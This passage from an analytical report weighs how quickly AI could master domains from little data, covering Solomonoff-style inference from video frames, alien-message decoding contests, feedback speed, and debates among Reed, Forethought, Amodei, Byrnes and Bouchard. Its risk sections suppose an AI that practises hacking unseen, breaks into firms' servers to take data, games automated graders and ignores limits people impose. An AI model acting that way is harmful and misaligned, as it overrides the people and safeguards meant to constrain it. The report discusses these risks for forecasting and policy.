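where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. Applied to 11 mm, this is about 8 × 10<sup>−12</sup> metres, less than a tenth of the width of an atom. A pixel is about 130 million times larger, so the camera is 27 bits too coarse. (The match with the 27 bits in *Einstein’s Arrogance* is a coincidence.)

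Even Newton's inverse-square law can't be confirmed from the video. Under that law, gravity is about three ten-millionths weaker one metre higher, which would change the 11 mm by about 3 nanometres. An inverse-cube law, or gravity that doesn't vary with height, would look the same on camera.

Video analysis can detect movements much smaller than a pixel. In 2014 Abe Davis and colleagues at MIT recovered speech from silent high-speed video of a crisp packet by measuring vibrations of about five thousandths of a pixel. That precision would supply about 8 of the missing 27 bits. Getting the rest by averaging would take more than 400 years of continuous video of falling apples, and would work only if nothing else disturbed the apples. But air resistance on an apple moving at one metre a second is about a million times larger than the relativistic effect.

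Even a perfect measurement of those three positions wouldn't help. The learner doesn't know the Earth's mass in advance, so it would interpret the correction as a slightly different value of *g*.

If the measurement errors are about a pixel, the three frames are almost exactly as probable under relativity as under Newton's theory, so they provide less than 10<sup>−16</sup> bits of evidence for one over the other. The frames can favour the whole family of theories, relativity among them, in which solid objects fall together through three-dimensional space. But any confidence in relativity over its rivals must come from the prior.

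Yudkowsky's sentence can still be true if taken literally. Solomonoff's learner gives every computable theory some weight from the start, so in a sense it would be considering relativity before it saw any video, and the falling apple would have almost nothing to do with it.

An atomic clock would provide much better evidence of relativity than a video camera, even in an ordinary room. In 2010, physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology raised an atomic clock by 33 centimetres and found that it ran faster, as the theory predicts.

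### Whether the prior could favour relativity

The best replies to titotal are therefore about the prior. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that an inverse-square pull is consistent with both Einstein's theory and Newton's, and asked why Newton's should be the default. Einstein's central equation is short for anyone who knows the geometry of curved spaces well, and that geometry might be as familiar to a superintelligence as flat space is to us. titotal answered that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols, and that someone simulating an apple would use neither theory and just program a constant downward force.

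The commenter replied that this confuses theories that are easy to compute with theories that are short to state. Programmers, for example, round positions to a fixed number of digits without believing that real positions come in steps. That seems right, and Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalise a theory for needing a lot of computation. But constant downward acceleration is shorter to state than either theory of gravity and fits the three frames equally well.

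General relativity might instead follow from other physics. The laws of electricity and magnetism led Einstein to special relativity, his theory of space and time without gravity, and from there to general relativity. Another route starts from quantum field theory, the modern theory of particles, in which the simplest particle that could carry gravity leads to Einstein's theory. A learner with good evidence for either starting point would need few extra bits to reach general relativity. titotal accepted that general relativity may well be the simplest theory for someone who knows what Einstein knew, but denied that three frames provide that knowledge. The commenter agreed that general relativity is much more natural given special relativity, and chose not to defend the three-frame claim.

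Other commenters suggested that the light in the frames could reveal the missing physics. Sunlight has a characteristic spectrum, and a cheap lens bends its colours by slightly different amounts. But a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and countless spectra produce the same three. Another suggestion was that apples couldn't exist in a purely Newtonian world, because atoms need quantum mechanics. A learner with unlimited computation could perhaps use this by simulating possible universes and checking which produce apples. titotal replied that a *picture* of an apple doesn't need atoms.

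The laws of physics also don't predict any pixels until someone specifies a camera, a planet of a certain size, and an apple in front of the lens. One commenter argued that these additions take far more bits than the laws. Since Solomonoff's prior penalises every bit equally, the learner might prefer a universe with more complicated laws if that made the picture easier to describe.

Another commenter guessed that the laws would fit in less than a kilobyte and the additions in about a megabyte, so the laws would be about a thousandth of the whole description. A rival theory that shortened the rest by 100 bits would start with 10<sup>30</sup> times the weight. More video would help, because the camera and the planet have to be described only once, while a better theory's advantage grows with every frame it predicts. The same commenter thought that a gigabyte of video of an apple falling in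 a forest might be enough, but nobody has tested any of these guesses.

### Attempts to decode unlabelled messages

People have tested an easier version of the story's first step, working out what an unlabelled string of bits means. In 2022 a LessWrong member posted *Contest: An Alien Message* to see whether learners with limited computation could do anything like what the story describes. Readers had two weeks to work out what process had generated a binary file.

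They needed two days. A participant called gjm saw that the file made sense as 2,095 numbers in the 64-bit format that most computers use for decimals. The first five are 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05. Others noticed that many numbers are followed by their negatives. Another participant, harfe, saw that some are half of an earlier number, and eventually found the whole rule:

1. Take the next two unused numbers, *x* and *y*.
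2. If either is bigger than 2 in size, ignoring its sign, write *x*/2 at the end of the list and mark only *x* as used.
3. Otherwise write *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x* at the end, and mark both as used.

A program of fewer than 20 lines then reproduced the file exactly, whereas zip compression had only reduced it to 59 per cent of its original size. Both kinds of step appear in the first eight numbers, which take up 512 bits.

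The solvers got a lot from so little data, but they also had a lot of prior knowledge. They knew the number format, and the contest rules had told them that a short program might exist. In *Alien Message Contest Solution*, the organiser calls the puzzle a little too easy, regrets using a standard format, and notes that the file contained every step of the calculation instead of a few measurements from a much larger system. A video of an apple is much more like a few measurements. The organiser also suspects that the alien backstory made many people reject the right format despite good evidence for it, so prior knowledge may have hindered people as well as helped them.

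A follow-up, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, used a program of similar length that did only whole-number arithmetic and took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author expected to be "shocked if anyone solved this one", and nobody had posted a solution there by May 2024. In the first contest, each number depended simply on one or two earlier ones, so solvers could find the rule piece by piece. But a short program can also hide its intermediate steps, and then being short does little to make it easier to find.

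Messages designed to be understood are much easier to decode. The astrophysicist René Heller published one with 1,902,341 bits, which is 7 × 359 × 757. All three factors are prime, which suggests seven pictures of 359 by 757 pixels. In *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, a thread on Physics Forums, one solver reports decoding it in a few hours, helped by long practice with binary numbers.

A sceptic on LessWrong objected that ordinary image and video files are compressed, so their bits don't form a grid that a learner could recognise. But with uncompressed images, a learner can look for the row length that makes neighbouring pixels most alike. Science News describes computer scientist Hector Zenil's more general method for finding the dimensions of an unknown message. A developer who wanted an AI to learn from video would presumably supply uncompressed frames anyway.

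Recovering a picture is still a long way from understanding it. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* describes A Sign in Space, a project in which an artist, a programmer and a scientist made a simulated alien signal for the public to interpret. In 2024 an American father and daughter worked out that it depicts five amino acids. They could recognise the amino acids only because chemists had already discovered them. The meaning of the amino acids in the message is still unresolved.

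### How much the story's people already knew

Yudkowsky's broader point, that people leave most of the information in rich data unused, has good support. The crisp packet is one example, and astronomy has many more. Astronomers can work out from a single point of light what a star is made of and whether a planet regularly passes in front of it. But they can interpret that light only because of physics that others established in laboratories on Earth.

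The people in the story have the same advantage. As one early reader objected, they have lived in a universe with its own physics and know thousands of years of science, so they can adapt familiar laws to fit the grids. In this report's terms, the grids are their marginal data, and their total data includes everything their civilisation has observed. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and argued that mathematicians in a different universe would still have invented calculus and the geometry of projections. That mathematics would let a learner express many possible theories, but it would still need observations to work out which one is true.

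Even with these advantages, the people in the story use more than the pictures to defeat the aliens. They first get access to the aliens' internet and read a handful of physics papers, which contain the results of the aliens' experiments.

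## How fast an AI could master domains with little data, and what that means for risk

The people in Yudkowsky's alien story could read the aliens' physics papers, but reading alone is rarely enough to master a practical skill. A learner also has to find out whether its attempts work, which takes seconds in some domains and years in others.

### Where the feedback comes from

Results in mathematics and programming are easy to check, since a computer can verify a formal proof or run a program through tests. The same is true in much of cyber security, because an attacker can practise on a copy of the target's software and see at once whether the break-in worked. Go can be simulated perfectly and weather forecasting has decades of records, but a learner can only find out what a new drug does by trying it and waiting for the results.

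| Domain | Source of feedback | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics, much of programming | Proof checker or automatic tests | Seconds to minutes |
| Breaking into computer systems | Copy of the target software | Minutes to hours |
| Go and chess | Exact rules | Seconds |
| Ten-day weather forecasts | Decades of records | None for old weather, ten days for new |
| Operating a robot | Physical trials | Minutes, plus repairs |
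| Treating a chronic disease | Patients | Months to years |
| Running a company or a ministry | Results that also depend on everyone else | Years, with no second try |

Progress has roughly followed this order. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of cyber tasks they could complete unaided, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. Driving took far longer. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, but Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

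Besides feedback, hacking and driving differ in how much harm a mistake can do. A failed hacking exercise does almost no harm, while a driving mistake can kill someone, so a self-driving car has to be much more reliable before anyone can use it. AI companies have also concentrated on code because it sells and speeds up their own research. And AI doesn't always master the domains with the clearest feedback first. Language models could write passable essays, which no verifier can check, years before they were good at mathematics, because they had so much writing to imitate.

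A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could get feedback on persuasion quickly, so persuasion may not belong near the bottom of the table. It takes about 110,000 conversations, by the same arithmetic as for drug trials, to tell whether one way of arguing persuades 51 per cent of people rather than 50. A service of that size has that many conversations within minutes. It would still need some way to find out whether people had changed their minds, and whether the change lasted.

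Fast feedback also helps only where there is room to improve. Grace notes that nobody can beat the best humans at noughts and crosses, and guesses that forks are already 95 per cent as good as they can be. She sees more room in contests, where being slightly better than the opponent is enough, and in work where thinking takes up most of the time. She doesn't count medicine as that kind of work.

### The case that AI needs practice in the world

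In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems may soon automate AI research, but doubts that they would then quickly become superintelligent at everything else from inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

He starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they have the chance to practise. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI developers, says each one takes an engineer about a week and is meant to fix one failure in a leading model. If skill in one area brought skill in others, developers wouldn't need to work through failures one by one.

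For most jobs, however, an AI has little to practise on. The internet is full of advice and commentary about work but has few step-by-step records of people doing it. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the product. As Reed puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of start-up funding). He finds that the language model Claude writes compelling advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He argues that greater sample efficiency wouldn't help where the relevant data don't exist at all.

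A system that practises in simulation can raise its score on the simulated task without getting better at the real one, and it can't tell the difference from inside the data centre. Reed reports that even in programming, maintainers of real software would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known test.

The last step in Reed's argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody can look up what customers will want, because their preferences show up only when someone offers them something. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, but his plan is useless about five minutes in because the other players don't do what he expected.

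The step about missing records is the most convincing. The one about markets is weaker than he suggests. Human entrepreneurs can't look up future preferences either, yet some guess much better than others, partly because new markets resemble old ones. GPT-6 Astra also complicates the claim about practice, because it learned unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few actions as people, though it may have practised on similar ones.

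The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the spread of those products through the economy. In a set of slides, Narayanan notes that an AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. He argues that AI now has to learn by doing, so the speed of adoption limits the speed of innovation. His example is self-driving cars, which have to drive on real roads to meet rare hazards but have to be fairly safe before anyone lets them drive there, so each expansion depends on lessons from the last one.

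### Old knowledge, few experiments and many copies

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a fast thinker would need fewer experiments, partly because it could find answers in old observations. In 1986, for example, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually thick blood, and the other that fish oil makes blood thinner. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. A model that has read most of the medical literature could look for millions of such links, but testing the resulting ideas would still take a great many trials.

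Prior knowledge sped up the design of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, but not the wait for trial results. Moderna settled the design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Researchers had spent years on related viruses and already knew which protein to copy and how to stabilise it. The trial that followed had 30,000 volunteers and had to run until enough of them had caught the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about eleven months after the genome was published, so a perfect designer would have saved only two days.

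Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a better designer would have found a quicker test, such as measuring antibodies in the blood to predict protection. Regulators later accepted antibody measurements for updated versions of the vaccine, but they trusted those measurements partly because the first trials had shown how well the vaccine protected people.

An AI can also learn through many copies at once. Ten thousand robots that each practise for an hour get more than a year of experience between them. Byrnes (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025) expects future systems to merge what their copies have learned, which people can't do. The gain is smaller if the copies have similar experiences, since the thousandth robot to open the same door learns little that is new.

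Copies can even cut some of the waiting between experiments by running tests in parallel, though this takes more tests in total. Finding the alloy's failure temperature to one part in 1,024 took ten tests, each chosen after seeing the previous result. If every test takes a week, that is ten weeks. A laboratory that tests 1,023 evenly spaced temperatures at once gets the same answer in one week. It can also test 31 temperatures, then 31 more within the gap where the bars began to fail, and finish in two weeks with 62 tests. This works because the laboratory knows in advance which temperatures could matter. Extra copies help much less if the first result determines what the next experiment should be about.

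### A learning method built in a data centre

Forethought answers Reed's view most directly. It accepts that trained networks transfer badly between domains, but says that learning *methods* transfer very well. The AlphaZero method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed to process text but also works for images, sound and robot control. So AI researchers in a data centre could build a system that learns well instead of teaching it every job.

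Reed anticipated this reply and asks how anyone could tell which of two learning methods is better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Forethought proposes developing a method on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and awkward government computer systems, along with a few tasks in the physical world. It argues that a method that works on all of these will probably work on other tasks too.

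The examples support this less than they seem to. Chess and Go both have exact rules, no hidden information and unlimited free practice. AlphaZero can't play poker without substantial changes, because its search assumes that both players can see everything. Forethought also makes Hassabis's point that brains which evolved for hunting can do science. But those brains developed in a messy physical and social world and later handled abstract problems, whereas a learner from a data centre would have to go from abstract problems to the messy world. The transformer is better evidence, though robots that use it still need a lot of demonstrations. A good new method would very likely work outside the data centre, but it is much less certain that it would still need little data there, because its prior might suit software better than physical tasks such as kitchen work.

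The new learner would also need records of the jobs, and many firms would refuse to share them because the records set them apart from their competitors. Forethought suggests two solutions. The AI company could pay more for the data than the firm expects to earn from it, perhaps in the AI company's own shares. Or it could train a private version for that firm's use only, which would be slower because nobody pools the data. Once one firm in a competitive industry accepts, the others will find it hard to refuse. Reed also thinks that firms with good data are in a stronger position than they realise, so Reed and Forethought disagree mainly about how long the bargaining would take.

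Forethought concedes that data shortages would slow AI research itself. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written articles and programs, but no such material would exist for a technique that an AI invented last week. Once AI surpasses human experts, developers also can't collect better examples from them, so the AI would have to construct its own.

It argues that this would delay an acceleration but not prevent it. Suppose the first big improvement takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on, for a total of 24 months. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, the total is 36 months, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. If it instead multiplied the first step's time by one, the second's by two, the third's by four, and so on, every step would take 12 months and there would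 be no acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, but nobody has measured it.

### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, takes a position between these two. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to be a biologist, imagines millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what would limit them:

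- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very capable AI could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming anyone all slow things down.
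- **Physics.** Nothing travels faster than light.

He expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing an animal experiment with one in a dish, or by building a bigger particle accelerator sooner. He thinks about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His reasons are that the same few people often make these discoveries, that many could have been made years earlier, and that some came from small, neglected projects.

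One of his examples partly points the other way. He notes that biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. For much of that time they didn't know what it was for. In 2005 several groups noticed that parts of it matched the DNA of viruses. They could see this only because databases by then contained enough viral DNA to compare. Cleverer biologists would probably have saved some of the 25 years, but not all. The fact that some scientists make repeated discoveries is also ambiguous evidence, since a famous scientist has more money and staff as well as more talent.

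Amodei's list still seems the best starting point, because it allows the answer to differ between domains. But it has a gap that matters for risk, which he points out. An AI that shares human values would respect the limits people impose, but one that doesn't might ignore them. For example, clinical trials are slow partly because doctors try not to hurt anyone, and such an AI might not take that care.

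### One gap, two forecasts

People learn from far less data than current AI systems do. Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, both infer from this that current methods lack something fundamental, but they draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a fairly simple learning method that nobody has found yet. Once researchers have a version that does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to follow in zero to two years, after at most about 30 person-years of further work. He expects such a system to learn new subjects quickly. Asked about cryptocurrency, it might start out knowing nothing, spend a day reading and trying out code, and then understand the subject more deeply than any human expert. He guesses that a single gaming computer's graphics chip might be enough to train such a system to human level.

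A standard objection is that somebody would have found such a powerful method by now if it existed. Byrnes replies that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with a million-dollar prize. These examples show that such a delay is possible, but not that the missing method is simple or that the remaining steps would be quick once someone had part of it. The brain is good evidence that efficient learning is possible, but we can't infer much from it about how much work copying it would take.

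Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, infers from the same gap that human-level AI is far away. The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. On Bouchard's figures, AlphaStar played for 60,000 years, while a professional player needs 23 years even on very generous assumptions, so people learn more than 2,500 times faster. (A LessWrong essay that Byrnes replied to gives AlphaStar's practice as 13,300 years, which would make the ratio less than 600.) Bouchard argues that more data can't close the gap because for many skills nobody has the data. Therapists, for example, almost never record their sessions, for privacy reasons. Bouchard also argues that a system that learns slowly can't keep up when the world changes.

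Bouchard puts the chance of human-level AI before the end of 2034 at well under one in 5,000, which is far too confident for an argument about an undiscovered method. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, also by Bouchard, lists data efficiency among six problems and says it is hard to predict how long each will take to solve. If so, it is hard to be nearly certain that nobody will solve them by 2034. Bouchard also claims that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific or technical field. But six months earlier, DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose programs and tests them automatically. It found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 tables of numbers in 48 multiplications, where the classic method from 1969 needs 49. As one would expect, this discovery came in a domain where checking an answer takes little computation.

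In response to the LessWrong essay's claim that the two views are nearly opposite, Byrnes said they sounded compatible to him. They are mostly compatible on timing. In 2025 he expected human-level AI in probably 5 to 25 years, so if it arrived suddenly in 2045, both he and Bouchard could claim to have been right. The size of the gap shows that a better learning method is possible, but not when someone will find it.

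### Which dangers need scarce data

Even if Reed is right about most of the economy, his argument gives little reassurance about domains where results are easy to check, and some of those are dangerous. An AI can practise breaking into computers entirely inside a data centre, and it can practise much of AI research there too.

Skill at hacking could also help an AI get round the other shortages. Many of the records that firms refuse to share are on servers, and an AI that could break into them wouldn't need permission. It couldn't steal skills that nobody had written down, but with money it could hire people who have them. An AI also doesn't have to learn efficiently to have large effects. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that companies can automate common office tasks by paying for enough data.

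Large physical projects are harder to hide and to speed up. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though von Neumann worked on it. A single system somewhat smarter than a person wouldn't make such a project quick either. A very large number of these systems might speed up the thinking, but building the factories would still take time.

### Warning time and policy

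Learning from the physical world leaves traces, because somebody has to order equipment, rent a laboratory, crash prototypes or recruit patients. Products that learn from use have customers, who notice when something goes wrong. This is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor are relatively calm about AI risk. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to step in.

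Reed also suggests that policymakers may be wrong to focus on how AI companies use their own models internally. This doesn't follow from his argument. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research inside those companies. A system could also practise hacking there unseen. If feedback determines how fast AI learns, outsiders should get plenty of warning about AI that can run a hospital, but much less about AI that can break into the hospital's computers. Physical traces help only if someone looks for and recognises them. For example, a firm that records a thousand employees for four months may look like any other firm buying productivity software.

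A big discovery in sample efficiency would shorten the warning further, because many forecasts and rules rely on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. Chinchilla, a language model from that year, took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, and a thousandth of that is about 1/17,000 of the European threshold. A single chip that does 100 trillion operations a second could complete that training in about ten weeks. Byrnes therefore thinks that knowing where the big data centres are would help only a little, since tens of thousands of groups could train such a system.

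His estimate is a guess about how much computation the brain does, and it may be far too low. But a less extreme discovery would cause the same kind of problem. If a new method cut the computation needed by a factor of 100, a model that is now well above the threshold could fall below it without losing any ability.

Fast learners would also make safety tests less reassuring. Testers usually measure what a model can do at the time of the test. A model that keeps learning might fail a test and, as Byrnes warns, work out the answer later. Testers would also have to measure how quickly it improves with practice.

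### What to watch

Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who takes rapid AI progress more seriously than he does. They discuss how to test whether the outside world limits AI's speed, a claim too broad for a simple yes-or-no forecast. Cotra suggests watching transfer learning, that is, how far training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Several other measurements would also help:

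| Measurement | If data hold AI back | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations a trained robot needs for an unfamiliar task | Still hours | A few minutes |
| Gap between domains with and without cheap verifiers | Stays wide unless someone collects new data | Narrows without new data |
| Best data saving in contests with a fixed amount of text | Levels off at ten- or twentyfold | Reaches a hundredfold or more |
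| Spending on human experts' demonstrations | Rises as models improve | Falls as models improve |
| New learning methods developed on digital tasks | Lose most of their advantage on robots and in laboratories | Keep most of it |

Spending is the weakest of these signs, because a company may keep buying data to gain the last few points of reliability. The test on robots and in laboratories would be the most informative, because it addresses the point on which Reed and Forethought disagree. A company could run a version of it now by taking a learning method tuned only on code and games, using it to teach a robot a task that appears nowhere in its training, and comparing the hours of demonstration it needs with the hours the older method needs.
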